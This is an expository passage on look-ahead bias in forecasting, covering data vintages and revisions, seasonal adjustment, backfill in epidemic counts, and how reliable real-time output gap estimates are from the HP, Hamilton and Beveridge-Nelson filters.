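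However, the transform still treats the window as a loop, with its end joined to its start. The inverse transform recovers the window exactly, but dropping or shrinking some of the waves distorts the edges. The right-hand edge holds the newest observations, which usually matter most for the forecast. Neural networks can also build the loop into the filters they learn. *FreqCycle* (2026) notes that many researchers multiply transforms as a faster way to compute a circular weighted average, which wraps around the window in the same way.

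Zhong and colleagues' DropoutTS avoids most of this problem by using the Fourier filter only to judge how noisy each window is. During training it works as follows:

1. Fit a least-squares line to the window and subtract it.
2. Transform the remainder and shrink the weak waves, with a threshold that depends on how evenly the power is spread across frequencies.
3. Transform back, add the line, and measure the average distance from the original window. This is the noise score.
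4. Use the score to set the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it does not memorise noise. Noisier windows get more dropout.

The forecasting network still receives the original data, so edge distortion can affect how it trains but does not enter its inputs.

Zhong and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.8% across six forecasting networks. Much of the gain on real data comes from the oldest network, Informer, whose mean squared error on electricity demand fell by 68%. For the two newest networks, both from 2024, the improvement was at most 1.6% in 12 of 14 comparisons. In *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the method and reduced forecasting error by 6.7% on average. They switch off the noise scoring after training, so it adds no work to a live forecast.

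The original study also tested whether the edges matter. On artificial data, the full method reduced the mean squared error from 1.159 to 1.076. Without detrending, the error rose to 1.642, much worse than not using the method. Detrending with a line through the end points gave 1.574.

This fits the theory, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the same test, a stripped-down version scored between 0.633 and 1.907 at different noise levels, with no clear pattern, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. The gains come from adjusting dropout to each window, so none of these results shows that a Fourier transform improves forecasts by itself.

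## What do revisions to published data do to forecasts?

A one-sided filter can still use later information if the observations have been revised since the forecast date. Most official statistics keep changing for years after they are first published, though interest rates do not. A trailing average calculated from today's figures for 2015 stops at the right month but includes values that nobody had in 2015.

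Agencies revise data because they publish before all the reports have arrived. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes the process for US output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis issues its first estimate about a month after the quarter ends and projects the components it lacks data for. It updates the estimate over the next two months, then generally each July for three years as tax records and other sources come in. About every five years, a benchmark revision adds new sources and sometimes new definitions. In October 1999, for example, the bureau began counting business software as investment.

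### One column for each publication date

Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a vintage. A vintage data set is a table with a row for each period and a column for each publication date. This small extract shows monthly changes in US payroll employment, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) and the revisions announced with it:

| Month | Published January 2026 | Published 11 February 2026 |
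|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | +56,000 | +41,000 |
| December 2025 | +50,000 | +48,000 |
| January 2026 | – | +130,000 |

Each column contains the data a forecaster had on that date. The latest two months in the January column average 53,000, but the same two months average 44,500 in the February column. A historical test that uses the February column for a January forecast therefore has look-ahead bias, even though the average is one-sided.

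*A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) presents a US data set with a vintage for the middle of every quarter since November 1965. Croushore and Stark assembled much of it from old printed publications, which did not always show when a figure came out. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* continues the work with monthly updates, and the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive also stores past vintages of economic series.

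One row can change a great deal. Here is annualised US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 in several vintages:

| Vintage | May 1977 | Aug 1977 | Aug 1979 | Late 1980 | Feb 1986 | May 1997 | May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, % | 5.2 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The first and last figures differ by only 0.2 points, but for several years forecasters worked with a figure near 9%.

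Smoothing does not necessarily remove these errors. It averages out noise that is independent from one period to the next, but a benchmark revision can move many periods in the same direction. Croushore and Stark report that US business investment grew by an average of 5.7% a year from late 1989 to late 1994 in the 1995 vintage of the data, but by 2.7% in the 1999 vintage. Much of that change came from a new method of calculating real output.

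### The payroll revisions of 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates payroll employment from a monthly survey, then adjusts the estimate once a year to match a nearly complete count based on unemployment insurance tax records. Its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (September 2025) put the revision for March 2025 at −911,000 jobs, or −0.6%. The final revision was −862,000 jobs, or −0.5%, according to its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Over the previous ten years, the average size of this revision had been 0.2%.

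According to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026), the bureau revised the number of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 (about 49,000 a month) to 181,000 (about 15,000 a month).

The next revision looks much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts it at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%, for March 2026, with the final figure due in February 2027. Some industries had larger percentage revisions, with retail employment 1% lower than the survey estimate and transportation and warehousing employment 2% higher.

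Because of these revisions, a historical test must calculate the change between two months using levels from the same vintage. Subtracting December's level in the January 2026 vintage from January's level in the February vintage would show a false loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs.

Second, a vintage does not contain everything forecasters knew. The bureau leaves the official payroll series unchanged when it announces a preliminary benchmark. Forecasters knew from September 2025 that the published level for March was probably about 0.6% too high, but the series was not corrected until the following February. A historical test can legitimately include the announcement as a separate input, starting on the day it came out.

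### News or noise?

Whether a forecaster should correct an early figure $P$ depends on why it differs from the final figure $F$. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguish two extreme cases.

If revisions are noise, the early figure $P$ is the final figure $F$ plus a measurement error $e$ that is unrelated to $F$, so $P=F+e$. If revisions are news, $P$ is the best forecast of $F$, and $F=P+n$, where $n$ is unrelated to anything known when the agency published $P$.

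To test for news, regress the revision on the early figure:

$$F-P=\alpha+\beta P+u.$$

Under news, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, as are the coefficients on any other data available at the time. Under pure noise,

$$\beta=-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the variances of the error and the final figure. If these are 1 and 4, $\beta$ is −0.2. A forecaster who sees an early figure five points above average should then expect a final figure only four points above average.

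Another check is to compare the variances of early and later estimates. Later estimates vary more if revisions are news, because each revision adds information, and less if revisions are noise, because each removes error.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to US gross national product from 1976 to 1982. The standard deviation of real growth was 4.0 percentage points in the estimate published 15 days after the quarter and 4.6 in the final one, which is consistent with the revisions being news. In the regression for real growth, $\beta$ was −0.01. Interest rates and stock returns did not predict the revisions either. One small revision, between the 45-day and 75-day estimates, was predictable.

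Unpredictable revisions can still be large. The revision from the 15-day estimate to the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2%.

Twenty-eight quarters are too few to determine how efficient the early estimates were. If the revisions were pure noise of this size, $\beta$ would be about −0.30. The standard error is about 0.1, so the data are hard to reconcile with pure noise but compatible with a mixture of mostly news and some noise. Croushore and Stark cite later studies that found revisions somewhat forecastable.

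Early figures for the US money stock behaved more like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest this may be because the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses judgement to adjust its output estimates before release, while the Federal Reserve, which also controls the money stock, may be reluctant to adjust its money figures in the same way.

The distinction affects how much weight a smoother should give the latest observation. In the earlier random-walk example, the Kalman filter gives it a weight of 0.2. If the latest figure contains extra measurement error that doubles its noise variance, and all older figures are final, the best weight falls to 0.11. If the revision to the latest figure is pure news, the agency has already made this kind of correction, and reducing the weight again would make the estimate worse.

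### Training on the figures forecasters had

Many forecasters download the latest vintage of the data, fit a model to its whole history, and forecast from the newest observations. Most of the training data have been through years of revision, while the observations used for the live forecast have hardly been revised.

Suppose the first estimate of employment growth is useless for predicting GDP growth, but its later revision contains information that also affects GDP. A regression of GDP growth on revised employment growth will find a relationship. In a live forecast, the model applies the coefficient from that regression to the first estimate, which only adds error.

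Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, propose training on inputs as they appeared at each date. A model fitted in 1997 would take its inputs for the first quarter of 1990 from the vintage available then. They also recommend using the first published GDP figure as the training target, even when the aim is to predict the revised one. If revisions are news, they cannot be predicted from the inputs, so including them in the target only makes the coefficients less precise.

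They tested this by predicting each quarter's real GDP growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. They refitted the model each quarter, made forecasts for 1990 to 1997, and measured the errors against GDP growth as published in January 1999.

| Training inputs | Training target | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| As published at each date | First release | 1.40 |
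| First releases only | First release | 1.59 |
| As published at each date | Latest at the forecast date | 1.62 |
| Latest at the forecast date | Latest at the forecast date | 1.71 |
| January 1999 vintage | January 1999 vintage | 1.86 |

The preferred method (first row) had a mean squared error a third lower than that of the conventional method (fourth row). It also did slightly better than the Blue Chip consensus of professional forecasters, whose typical error was 1.48. The journal version, *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting* (Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, 2003), again favours real-time training over the conventional approach.

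The second row differs from the first because the agencies revise the figures for a quarter's earlier months before the quarter ends. Using only first releases leaves out those revisions.

The benefit of the first-release target is probably smaller than it appears in the table, where the mean squared error is 25% lower in the first row than in the third. For a model with one input, Koenig and colleagues calculate an expected reduction of about 6.5% with 20 quarters of training data and under 1% with 200. Their own model has 15 inputs, which makes the coefficients harder to estimate precisely and the benefit larger. Chance may also explain part of the 25%, since there were only 32 forecasts.

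The last row, which uses revised data throughout, has the largest error. Look-ahead bias can therefore make a model appear worse than it is, because revised inputs may have a different relationship with the target. The better-known danger is that it makes a model appear better. Croushore and Stark cite a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch in which the US index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much better with revised data than with the data available at the time.

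The choice of data vintage does not always change which model forecasts best. For German GDP, *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models* reports that the vintage has minimal effects on the relative performance of different indicators, but that revised data may understate the value of surveys when indicators are combined. *Forecasting with a Real Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* likewise concludes that the vintage matters for some questions, such as how many past values to include in a model of a single series, but not for others.

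Kumar (2026), in *The Output Gap*, found that the ranking of methods for forecasting US output growth depended on whether the data were revised or real-time. HP filter estimates of the output gap (output minus its trend) reduced forecast errors with revised data, but models that treat the trend and cycle as hidden components did best in real time. Data revisions and changes in the estimated trend can both make revised gaps differ from real-time ones, so this result does not show which was responsible.

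### Seasonal adjustment brings later data into the history

Vintages also matter for series that agencies seasonally adjust. To adjust a December figure, the agency estimates how much higher or lower Decembers usually are, partly from later Decembers. Today's adjusted history is therefore the output of a two-sided filter, even if the forecaster then applies a one-sided filter to it.

One standard step of X-11, a widely used seasonal adjustment method, averages the same month over five years with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Suppose sales in December 2025 are 90 units higher than the seasonal pattern implied. Leaving aside the other steps, this raises the seasonal estimate for December 2024 by 20 units and the estimate for December 2023 by 10. Adjusted sales for those months fall by the same amounts. A model trained on this history could learn that a low adjusted December is followed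 by a high one, even though the high December made the earlier one look low.

Agencies compute the latest seasonally adjusted figures with one-sided filters because the data from later years don't exist yet, much as Musgrave's filters replace the Henderson filter at the end of a trend. A model trained on older, revised figures therefore learns from two-sided inputs but receives one-sided ones in live use.

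In the payroll benchmark of February 2026, unadjusted data were open to revision back to April 2024 and seasonally adjusted data back to January 2021, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* (2026). Any changes to the adjusted data in the 39 months between those dates would come from re-estimating the seasonal pattern, since the underlying counts stayed the same.

US consumer prices are a clearer example because revisions to past seasonally adjusted inflation come almost entirely from the seasonal adjustment. Croushore and Stark note that the agency revises this series only when it updates the seasonal factors or the base year. A new base year rescales the whole index and leaves inflation the same apart from rounding.

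The simplest remedy is to use the adjusted series from the vintage available at each forecast date. If no such vintage exists, the forecaster can rerun the seasonal adjustment at each date using only the unadjusted data up to then. The forecaster can also remove the seasonal pattern by harmonic regression, with coefficients estimated from past data. A third alternative is the 12-month change in the unadjusted series. It removes a stable seasonal pattern without using later data, but it lags a steady change in monthly growth by 5.5 months. If the agency also revises the unadjusted series, all three alternatives need vintages of that series.

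### COVID-19 counts that fill in later

Epidemic data often have a more predictable kind of revision, called backfill. When health departments count cases by test date, results that arrive late raise the totals for earlier days, so the counts for the most recent days are too low at first.

Suppose an epidemic is flat at 1,000 cases a day. Laboratories report 40% of each day's cases within one day, 70% within two, 90% within three and all of them within four. The four latest daily counts will then be 1,000, 900, 700 and 400, which looks like a rapid decline.

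Smoothing does not fix this. A trailing seven-day average gives 857, and a straight line fitted to the same seven days gives 589 at the latest date. The line does worse because it tracks trends without delay, so it follows the false decline more closely.

A forecaster who knows the reporting pattern can correct each count by dividing it by the share of cases usually reported by then. Here, dividing 400 by 0.4 gives the correct 1,000. The correction fails when reporting speeds change, for example during a holiday or when a surge in cases overwhelms laboratories.

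In a historical test on finalised counts, the model in the example would receive a seven-day average of 1,000, while a live forecaster would have had 857. Such a test would probably overstate accuracy most at short horizons, where forecasts depend most on the latest counts.

Finalised data can also favour some models over others. Suppose two indicators of illness track cases equally well once complete, but one is complete within three days and the other takes three weeks. They would score equally in a test on finalised data, although the faster one is more useful in a live forecast.

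## How unreliable are real-time trend estimates, and does any method fix them?

Economists usually study the reliability of real-time trend estimates by looking at the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its potential. Nobody observes potential output, so many economists estimate it as the trend in output, often with the HP filter. For US data, the filter's estimate of the latest quarter's gap has later turned out to have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Several newer methods have much smaller revisions, but some only because they never use later observations, which does not make their estimates more accurate.

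Central banks need to know the gap at once, because interest rates affect demand and inflation only after a delay. A well-known guide, proposed by John Taylor in 1993, sets the interest rate at

$$i=2+\pi+0.5\,(\pi-2)+0.5\,c,$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $c$ is the output gap, all in percent. If inflation is 2% and the gap is −4%, the rule gives an interest rate of 2%. If later data show that the gap was really zero, the rate should have been 4%.

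In 1975, official estimates put US output more than 10% below potential, largely because they had missed a slowdown in productivity growth. Some methods that gave a similar figure at the time now give a gap between output and potential of near zero for that recession. Under Taylor's rule, a ten-point error in this gap changes the recommended interest rate by five percentage points.

### Four estimates of the same gap

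The best-known measurements come from Orphanides and van Norden (1999), in *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*. They applied eight methods to US output and estimated the gap for every quarter from 1966 to 1997, first with the data published at the time, then with the data published in early 1999. The two estimates differ for several reasons, so they also computed two intermediate estimates.

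| Estimate | Data published in | Observations used | Model parameters estimated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The following quarter | Up to the date | Data up to the date |
| Quasi-real | 1999 | Up to the date | Data up to the date |
| Quasi-final | 1999 | Up to the date | Full sample |
| Final | 1999 | Full sample | Full sample |

The total revision is then the sum of three differences:

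$$\underbrace{(\text{final}-\text{quasi-final})}_{\text{later observations}}+\underbrace{(\text{quasi-final}-\text{quasi-real})}_{\text{changed parameters}}+\underbrace{(\text{quasi-real}-\text{real-time})}_{\text{revised data}}.$$

The quasi-final estimate exists only for unobserved components models, which treat the trend and the cycle as hidden quantities and estimate them with the Kalman filter. The HP filter has no parameters to estimate once the user has set the penalty, so its final estimate minus its quasi-real estimate already isolates the effect of later observations.

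The next table shows the results. The "revision ratio" is the standard deviation of the revision divided by that of the final gap. The last two columns are standard deviations in percentage points of output.

| Method | Correlation, real-time with final | Revision ratio | Opposite signs | Total revision | Part from revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP filter | 0.53 | 1.03 | 40% | 1.77 | 0.59 |
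| Harvey-Jaeger model | 0.56 | 0.92 | 41% | 1.43 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic trend | 0.65 | 0.93 | 34% | 2.36 | 1.04 |
| Clark model | 0.77 | 0.65 | 31% | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Watson model | 0.78 | 0.63 | 51% | 2.16 | 0.95 |
| Beveridge-Nelson | 0.79 | 0.87 | 21% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Straight line | 0.81 | 0.57 | 52% | 2.83 | 1.20 |
| Line with a bend in 1973 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 12% | 1.54 | 1.06 |

The HP filter had the lowest correlation, and its revisions varied slightly more than the gap. Later observations account for about 84% of the variance of those revisions, revised data for about 11%, and the correlation between the two for the rest. More accurate initial data would therefore have helped only a little.

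The causes of revisions differ for other methods. In the Watson model, which assumes constant long-run growth, changed parameters contributed more to the revisions than later observations did, because each re-estimate lowered the growth rate. In the Beveridge-Nelson decomposition, nearly the whole revision came from revised data, according to Orphanides and van Norden's own figures, although they conclude that revised data were not the main source of revisions for any method.

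A high correlation can also be misleading. With a straight-line trend, the real-time and final gaps have a correlation of 0.81, yet they had opposite signs more than half the time. The real-time gap averaged −3.5% and the final gap +1.5%, and correlation doesn't measure this difference in averages.

The line with a bend did best, but the researchers chose the bend with hindsight. They placed it at the end of 1973 and let the method use it from 1977, reasoning that economists had recognised the slowdown by then. A forecaster in 1977 would have had to decide whether there was a bend at all, and choose its date, without knowing that the slowdown would last.

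In real time, all eight methods also underestimated the output gap on average around business cycle peaks, when a central bank most needs to know that the economy is overheating. The HP filter's estimate was 2.3 points too low because its trend had risen with output and the data did not yet include the coming fall. The errors were also persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between the HP filter's revisions in successive quarters. If that correlation fades at a constant rate, about three quarters of an error remains after a year, so waiting a quarter or two for a better estimate does not help much.

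### Small revisions can hide large errors

It is tempting to rank methods by the size of their revisions, but the final estimate is still an estimate. If $g$ is the true gap, $f$ the final estimate and $r$ the real-time one, then

$$g-r=(g-f)+(f-r).$$

Researchers can measure only the second bracket, the revision. In the earlier example of a random walk observed with noise, the error variance was 0.2 in real time and 0.111 with hindsight. If the estimates make the best use of the data, the two brackets are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the real-time error variance, and the revision has a variance of 0.089. Revisions therefore account for less than half of the real-time error variance in this example.

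Orphanides and van Norden therefore take large revisions as proof that a real-time estimate was unreliable, because the total error is probably larger still, but they conclude little from small revisions. They warn against ranking methods by the size of their revisions. In *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020) give the extreme case of a model that always estimates the same gap, which would have no revisions but would be useless.

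The Beveridge-Nelson decomposition comes close to this extreme. Later observations hardly changed its estimates. But its final gap had a standard deviation of only 0.5%, and the recessions of 1982 and 1991 were hard to distinguish from noise.

The eight final estimates also disagreed with one another. The highest and lowest often differed by more than 4% of output, and usually at least one was positive while another was negative. Most of them must therefore be substantially wrong, even with decades of hindsight.

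A model's error margins assume that the model is correct, so they do not solve the problem. The Watson model's final gap estimates often fell outside the 95% range the model had given in real time. The Clark model's final estimates never did, but that shows only that its estimates are consistent with one another.

### Hamilton's regression filter

Hamilton proposed a replacement for the HP filter that uses no later observations. He defines the cycle as the amount by which a series differs from what one would have predicted two years earlier. For quarterly data, the user runs the regression

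$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1y_{t-8}+\beta_2y_{t-9}+\beta_3y_{t-10}+\beta_4y_{t-11}+v_t,$$

takes the fitted value as the trend and the residual $v_t$ as the cycle. His argument for two years is that the main reason for forecast errors at that horizon is whether a recession or recovery happens in between.

If a historical test estimates the regression's coefficients once on the full sample, later data slightly affect every value. Hamilton points out that this influence disappears as the sample grows. A forecaster can avoid it completely by re-estimating at each date, or by using the simple change $y_t-y_{t-8}$, which has no coefficients and gives very similar results in most of his applications.

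Revisions to estimates from Hamilton's filter are small. Quast and Wolters (2020), in *Reliable Real-time Output Gap Estimates Based on a Modified Hamilton Filter*, compared real-time and final estimates of the US output gap from 1965 to 2017. The revision ratio was 0.29 for Hamilton's filter and 0.97 for the HP filter. Real-time and final estimates had different signs in 6% of quarters with Hamilton's filter and 31% with the HP filter. Nearly all the revision with Hamilton's filter came from revised data.

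Barbarino and colleagues found a worse ratio for the same filter, 0.48, probably because they started each estimation in 1960, while Quast and Wolters mostly used data from 1947 onward. Their first real-time estimate, in 1965, therefore had 12 usable observations for estimating five coefficients. In their results for 1998 to 2013, when the samples were much longer, the ratio was 0.28.

But Moura (2022), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter: Comment*, shows that Hamilton's filter has some of the faults that Hamilton found in the HP filter. If the series is a random walk, the regression coefficients converge to one for $y_{t-8}$ and zero for the other terms, so the cycle is the sum of the last eight quarterly changes. Values of the cycle one quarter apart share seven of those eight changes, so their correlation is 7/8, even though the changes themselves are unpredictable.

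Moura repeated Hamilton's own example with data to 2019. The correlation between the stock-price cycle and its previous value was 0.89 under Hamilton's filter and 0.76 under the HP filter. For consumption, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.81. The two cycles also appeared to predict each other under Hamilton's filter, as they had under the HP filter.

Forecasters cannot use the HP filter's cycle as a model input, because its persistence comes partly from future data. They can use Hamilton's cycle, whose persistence comes from overlapping past changes. But that overlap makes it a poor forecast target, because much of next quarter's cycle is already known, as with the 36-month mean return.

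Moura also objects to the trend's timing. For a random walk, the trend is the value from two years earlier, plus two years of average growth if the series has a drift. It is therefore right on average when growth is steady, but it shows every change of direction two years late. In stock prices, the trend follows the late-1990s rise, the fall in 2001 and 2002, and the 2008 crash exactly eight quarters late.

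This delay can matter for policy. In late 2010, Taylor's rule with Hamilton's gap would have set an interest rate more than three percentage points above the actual one, according to Barbarino and colleagues. By then, the filter was comparing output with its level two years earlier, in the middle of the recession, which probably made a weak economy look strong even though the filter's estimates were stable throughout.

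The choice of eight quarters is also somewhat arbitrary, and choosing four would halve the variance of the cycle in a random walk.

### Averaging over several horizons

Quast and Wolters keep Hamilton's method but average the forecast errors from nine regressions, with horizons from 4 to 12 quarters. Their main reason is that a single horizon treats cycles of different lengths very unevenly. For a random walk, Hamilton's method takes the change over eight quarters. This removes an eight-quarter cycle, because the cycle is back at the same point, and doubles a 16-quarter cycle, because it is at the opposite point. The modified filter subtracts an average of the values from 4 to 12 quarters ago, which treats cycles more evenly. The table shows the height of each cycle in the estimated gap, relative to its height in the data.

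| Length of cycle | Hamilton's filter | Modified filter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 quarters | 0 | 1.11 |
| 16 quarters | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 32 quarters | 1.41 | 1.33 |

The trend is also much smoother, since the noise of a single quarter two years ago no longer passes straight into it. The revision ratio stays at 0.29. But Moura's point about timing still applies, because the trend is made up of values that are eight quarters old on average.

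The pandemic made the difference between Hamilton's filter and the modified version easy to see. US output collapsed in the second quarter of 2020 and mostly recovered in the next. *Trend-Cycle Decomposition in the Presence of Large Shocks* (Kamber, Morley and Wong, 2024) shows that Hamilton's gap jumped in the second quarter of 2022, exactly two years later, and fell back in the third. Nothing unusual had happened to output in 2022, and the jump was a base effect, as in a 12-month average. The modified filter spreads the effect over about two years, which removes the spike but leaves a smaller distortion that is harder to recognise.

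### The Beveridge-Nelson filter

Beveridge and Nelson defined the trend in 1981 as the long-run forecast of a series, after subtracting the growth that one would expect anyway. If output is below the level it will eventually return to, the gap is negative. In symbols, with $\mu$ for average growth per period,

$$\tau_t=\lim_{j\to\infty}E_t\left[y_{t+j}-j\mu\right].$$

The forecast uses only data up to date $t$, so the method is one-sided apart from the estimation of its parameters.

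The simplest forecasting model shows why the original version gives such odd gaps. In this model, each quarter's growth above average equals a fraction $\phi$ of the previous quarter's excess plus a surprise. A surprise of 1% then raises output by $1/(1-\phi)$ percent in the long run. With $\phi=0.3$, the trend rises by 1.43% at once while output has risen by only 1%, so an unexpectedly good quarter lowers the gap, whereas most economists would expect it to raise the gap.

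Kamber, Morley and Wong changed this in 2018 by restricting the model. They use many past quarters and fix the sum of the coefficients, $\rho$, so that a surprise moves the trend only a little. If $\delta$ is the variance of the trend's movements divided by the variance of the surprises, then

$$\delta=\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

A 1% surprise therefore moves the trend by $\sqrt{\delta}$ percent. In the 2018 version, $\delta$ was 0.24 for US output, so the trend moved by about half of each surprise. The 2024 version sets $\delta$ to make the trend as smooth as possible, which gives 0.02, so the trend moves by about a seventh of each surprise. It also measures average growth over the last 40 quarters, so a lasting slowdown gradually enters the trend.

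Both versions had small revisions, even with the pandemic in the sample. In 2018 and 2019, the real-time HP gap was close to zero, and later data raised it towards the refined Beveridge-Nelson filter's real-time estimates. Over 1970 to 2018, the refined filter's real-time gap had a correlation of 0.58 with the final HP gap, only slightly higher than the one-sided HP filter's 0.55. Kamber and colleagues used the latest published data throughout, so this comparison does not capture the effect of data revisions.

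They also extended the US data with an invented future in which output grows steadily until 2038, then falls by 10% in one quarter, with 25% of the fall permanent. The refined filter broadly separated the permanent part from the temporary one. Hamilton's filter showed the gap falling by 10.6 points when the temporary fall was 7.5. The two-sided HP filter showed a boom in the quarters before the shock, although output had been exactly on trend. This is look-ahead bias, because the coming fall had pulled down the filter's estimate of the earlier trend.

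This test favours the Beveridge-Nelson filter somewhat, because its designers wrote the scenario. A more serious limitation is that the user decides in advance how much of each surprise belongs to the trend. The 2018 and 2024 versions agree on most movements but differ on 2020, when the trend drops sharply and recovers a quarter later in the earlier version and barely moves in the newer one. Later data have hardly changed either estimate, so we cannot tell which is right from the size of the revisions.

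### Repairing the HP filter

A more cautious approach is to keep the HP filter and extend the series with forecasts, as statistical agencies do with the Henderson filter. Quast and Wolters added four quarters of forecasts and cut the HP filter's revision ratio by 27%, but Kamber and colleagues report that similar forecasts made little difference in their earlier work. Barbarino and colleagues found a large improvement, though their breakdown suggests that it came mainly from errors that happened to offset each other. The error due to missing observations was as large as before.

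The boosted HP filter applies the HP filter again to whatever the first pass left over and adds the result to the trend. If the matrix $S$ holds the HP weights, the trend after $m$ passes is

$$\left[I-(I-S)^m\right]y.$$

For two passes this equals $(2S-S^2)\,y$. At the latest quarter of a long sample, the ordinary filter with a penalty of 1600 has a leverage of 0.20 and keeps 0.156 of the noise variance. Because $S$ is symmetric, 0.156 is also the last diagonal entry of $S^2$, so the leverage after two passes is $2\times0.20-0.156$, or about 0.24.

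Each further pass of boosting brings the trend closer to the latest observation. With enough passes, the trend equals the data at every date, so the gap is always zero and later observations don't change the estimates. Users stop well before that, but smaller revisions after boosting could simply mean that the filter smooths less. Boosting may help describe a trend that bends sharply in the past, but it adds no information at the end of the sample.

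### Adding information from unemployment

No filter of a single series can recover the information in later observations, but a second series can supply some of that information. When output falls below potential, unemployment usually rises above its normal rate, a relationship known as Okun's law. If output falls and unemployment does not move, the fall is more likely to be noise or a change in the trend.

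Barbarino and colleagues tested this with US data published between 1965 and early 2019. The table's second column uses the standard deviation of the revisions, as before, and the third uses their root mean square, which also counts a constant bias.

| Method | Revision ratio | Ratio including bias | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP filter | 1.05 | 1.05 | 59% |
| HP filter extended with forecasts | 0.67 | 0.74 | 73% |
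| Hamilton's filter | 0.48 | 0.51 | 84% |
| Straight line | 0.43 | 1.22 | 34% |
| Hidden-components model, output only | 0.73 | 1.00 | 65% |
| The same with inflation | 0.70 | 0.81 | 77% |
| The same with unemployment | 0.49 | 0.56 | 81% |
| The same with both | 0.43 | 0.50 | 83% |

The HP filter's real-time reliability barely changed with two more decades of data. Adding unemployment to the hidden-components model cut the revision ratio by a third, mostly because the model depended less on later observations. Adding only inflation mainly reduced the bias.

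This is the most convincing fix because the improvement comes from additional evidence about the present. It is still incomplete, since in the three years before business cycle peaks, the model with unemployment had revisions about as large as the gap itself when bias is included.

### Did the Federal Reserve do better?

US Federal Reserve staff also estimate the output gap, combining several models with their own judgement. Their early record was poor. From 1966 to 1993, the standard deviation of their real-time estimates was 3.8 points, and that of the later revisions to those estimates was 2.6 points.

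In 2016, Edge and Rudd reported that the staff's estimates had become much more reliable from the mid-1990s. Barbarino and colleagues confirmed this with data that include the Great Recession, comparing real-time estimates with the staff's estimates as of the end of 2013. The standard deviation of the revisions fell from 3.4 points in 1975–1997 to 1.05 points in 1998–2013, and the average revision fell from 2.4 points to 0.6. In the later period, the staff's gap estimates were about as stable as those from the best models.

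Quast and Wolters, in *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, dispute the size of this improvement. They found that it depends heavily on the date of the estimates treated as final. The largest changes came after recessions, when economists revised their models and, with them, their estimates for up to two decades of history. Once the final estimates include the revisions that followed the financial crisis, the improvement is much smaller than Edge and Rudd found. Real-time estimates no longer tend to put the gap too low, but the revisions are still as large as the gap itself.

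Both sides agree that the bias has shrunk. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from how Barbarino and colleagues set up their comparison. Their final estimates date from the end of 2013, so the real-time estimates for 2012 and 2013 had little time to be revised. The Great Recession also made the gap vary more, which lowers the revision ratio even if the revisions stay the same size. The dispute is a good reason to leave out the last few years when measuring revisions, and to check the result against more than one final date.

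### Do real-time gaps help forecasts?

Forecasters can test a real-time gap by checking whether it improves predictions of something observable. Inflation is a natural choice because, in economic theory, it tends to rise when output is above potential. In a 2005 study, Orphanides and van Norden found that many final gaps appeared to predict US inflation well, but that real-time estimates of the same gaps did much worse. A researcher who tested only the final gaps would have recommended inputs that were unavailable when the forecasts had to be made.

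In later data, real-time gaps forecast inflation about as well as revised ones. Barbarino and colleagues forecast inflation from 1990 to 2013 with 12 versions of the gap. At a horizon of a year, using the real-time gap instead of the one estimated in late 2013 typically raised the error by only 2% to 3%, and with the HP filter the real-time gap did slightly better. This doesn't show that the gap is useful for forecasting, because inflation was quiet in those years and no version was clearly better than the others. Quast and Wolters likewise found that adding a gap to a forecast based on past inflation did not reliably improve it.

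The choice of filter matters more for forecasts of output growth. If the gap is negative, growth should later be above average as output returns to its trend. Quast and Wolters's forecast errors for US growth were up to 26% smaller with the modified Hamilton filter than with the real-time HP gap. This compares only filters, so it does not show that forecasts using any of them are more accurate than forecasts without a gap.

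It is also unclear which method is best. Quast and Wolters forecast growth more than a year ahead more accurately with either Hamilton filter than with the 2018 Beveridge-Nelson filter. Kamber and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Barbarino, Berge and Stella in which the Beveridge-Nelson filter did better than Hamilton's on revisions and on forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. In Kumar's real-time comparison, hidden-components models did best.

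Estimating trend inflation poses the same real-time problem. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) uses a neural network to compute the trend in US inflation from 122 economic indicators. Standard models include random shocks to the trend, which they have to infer from the data. *Deep-π* has no such shocks, so once the network is fitted, the trend for a month depends only on indicators up to that month. Later data can change it only when the researcher refits the network.

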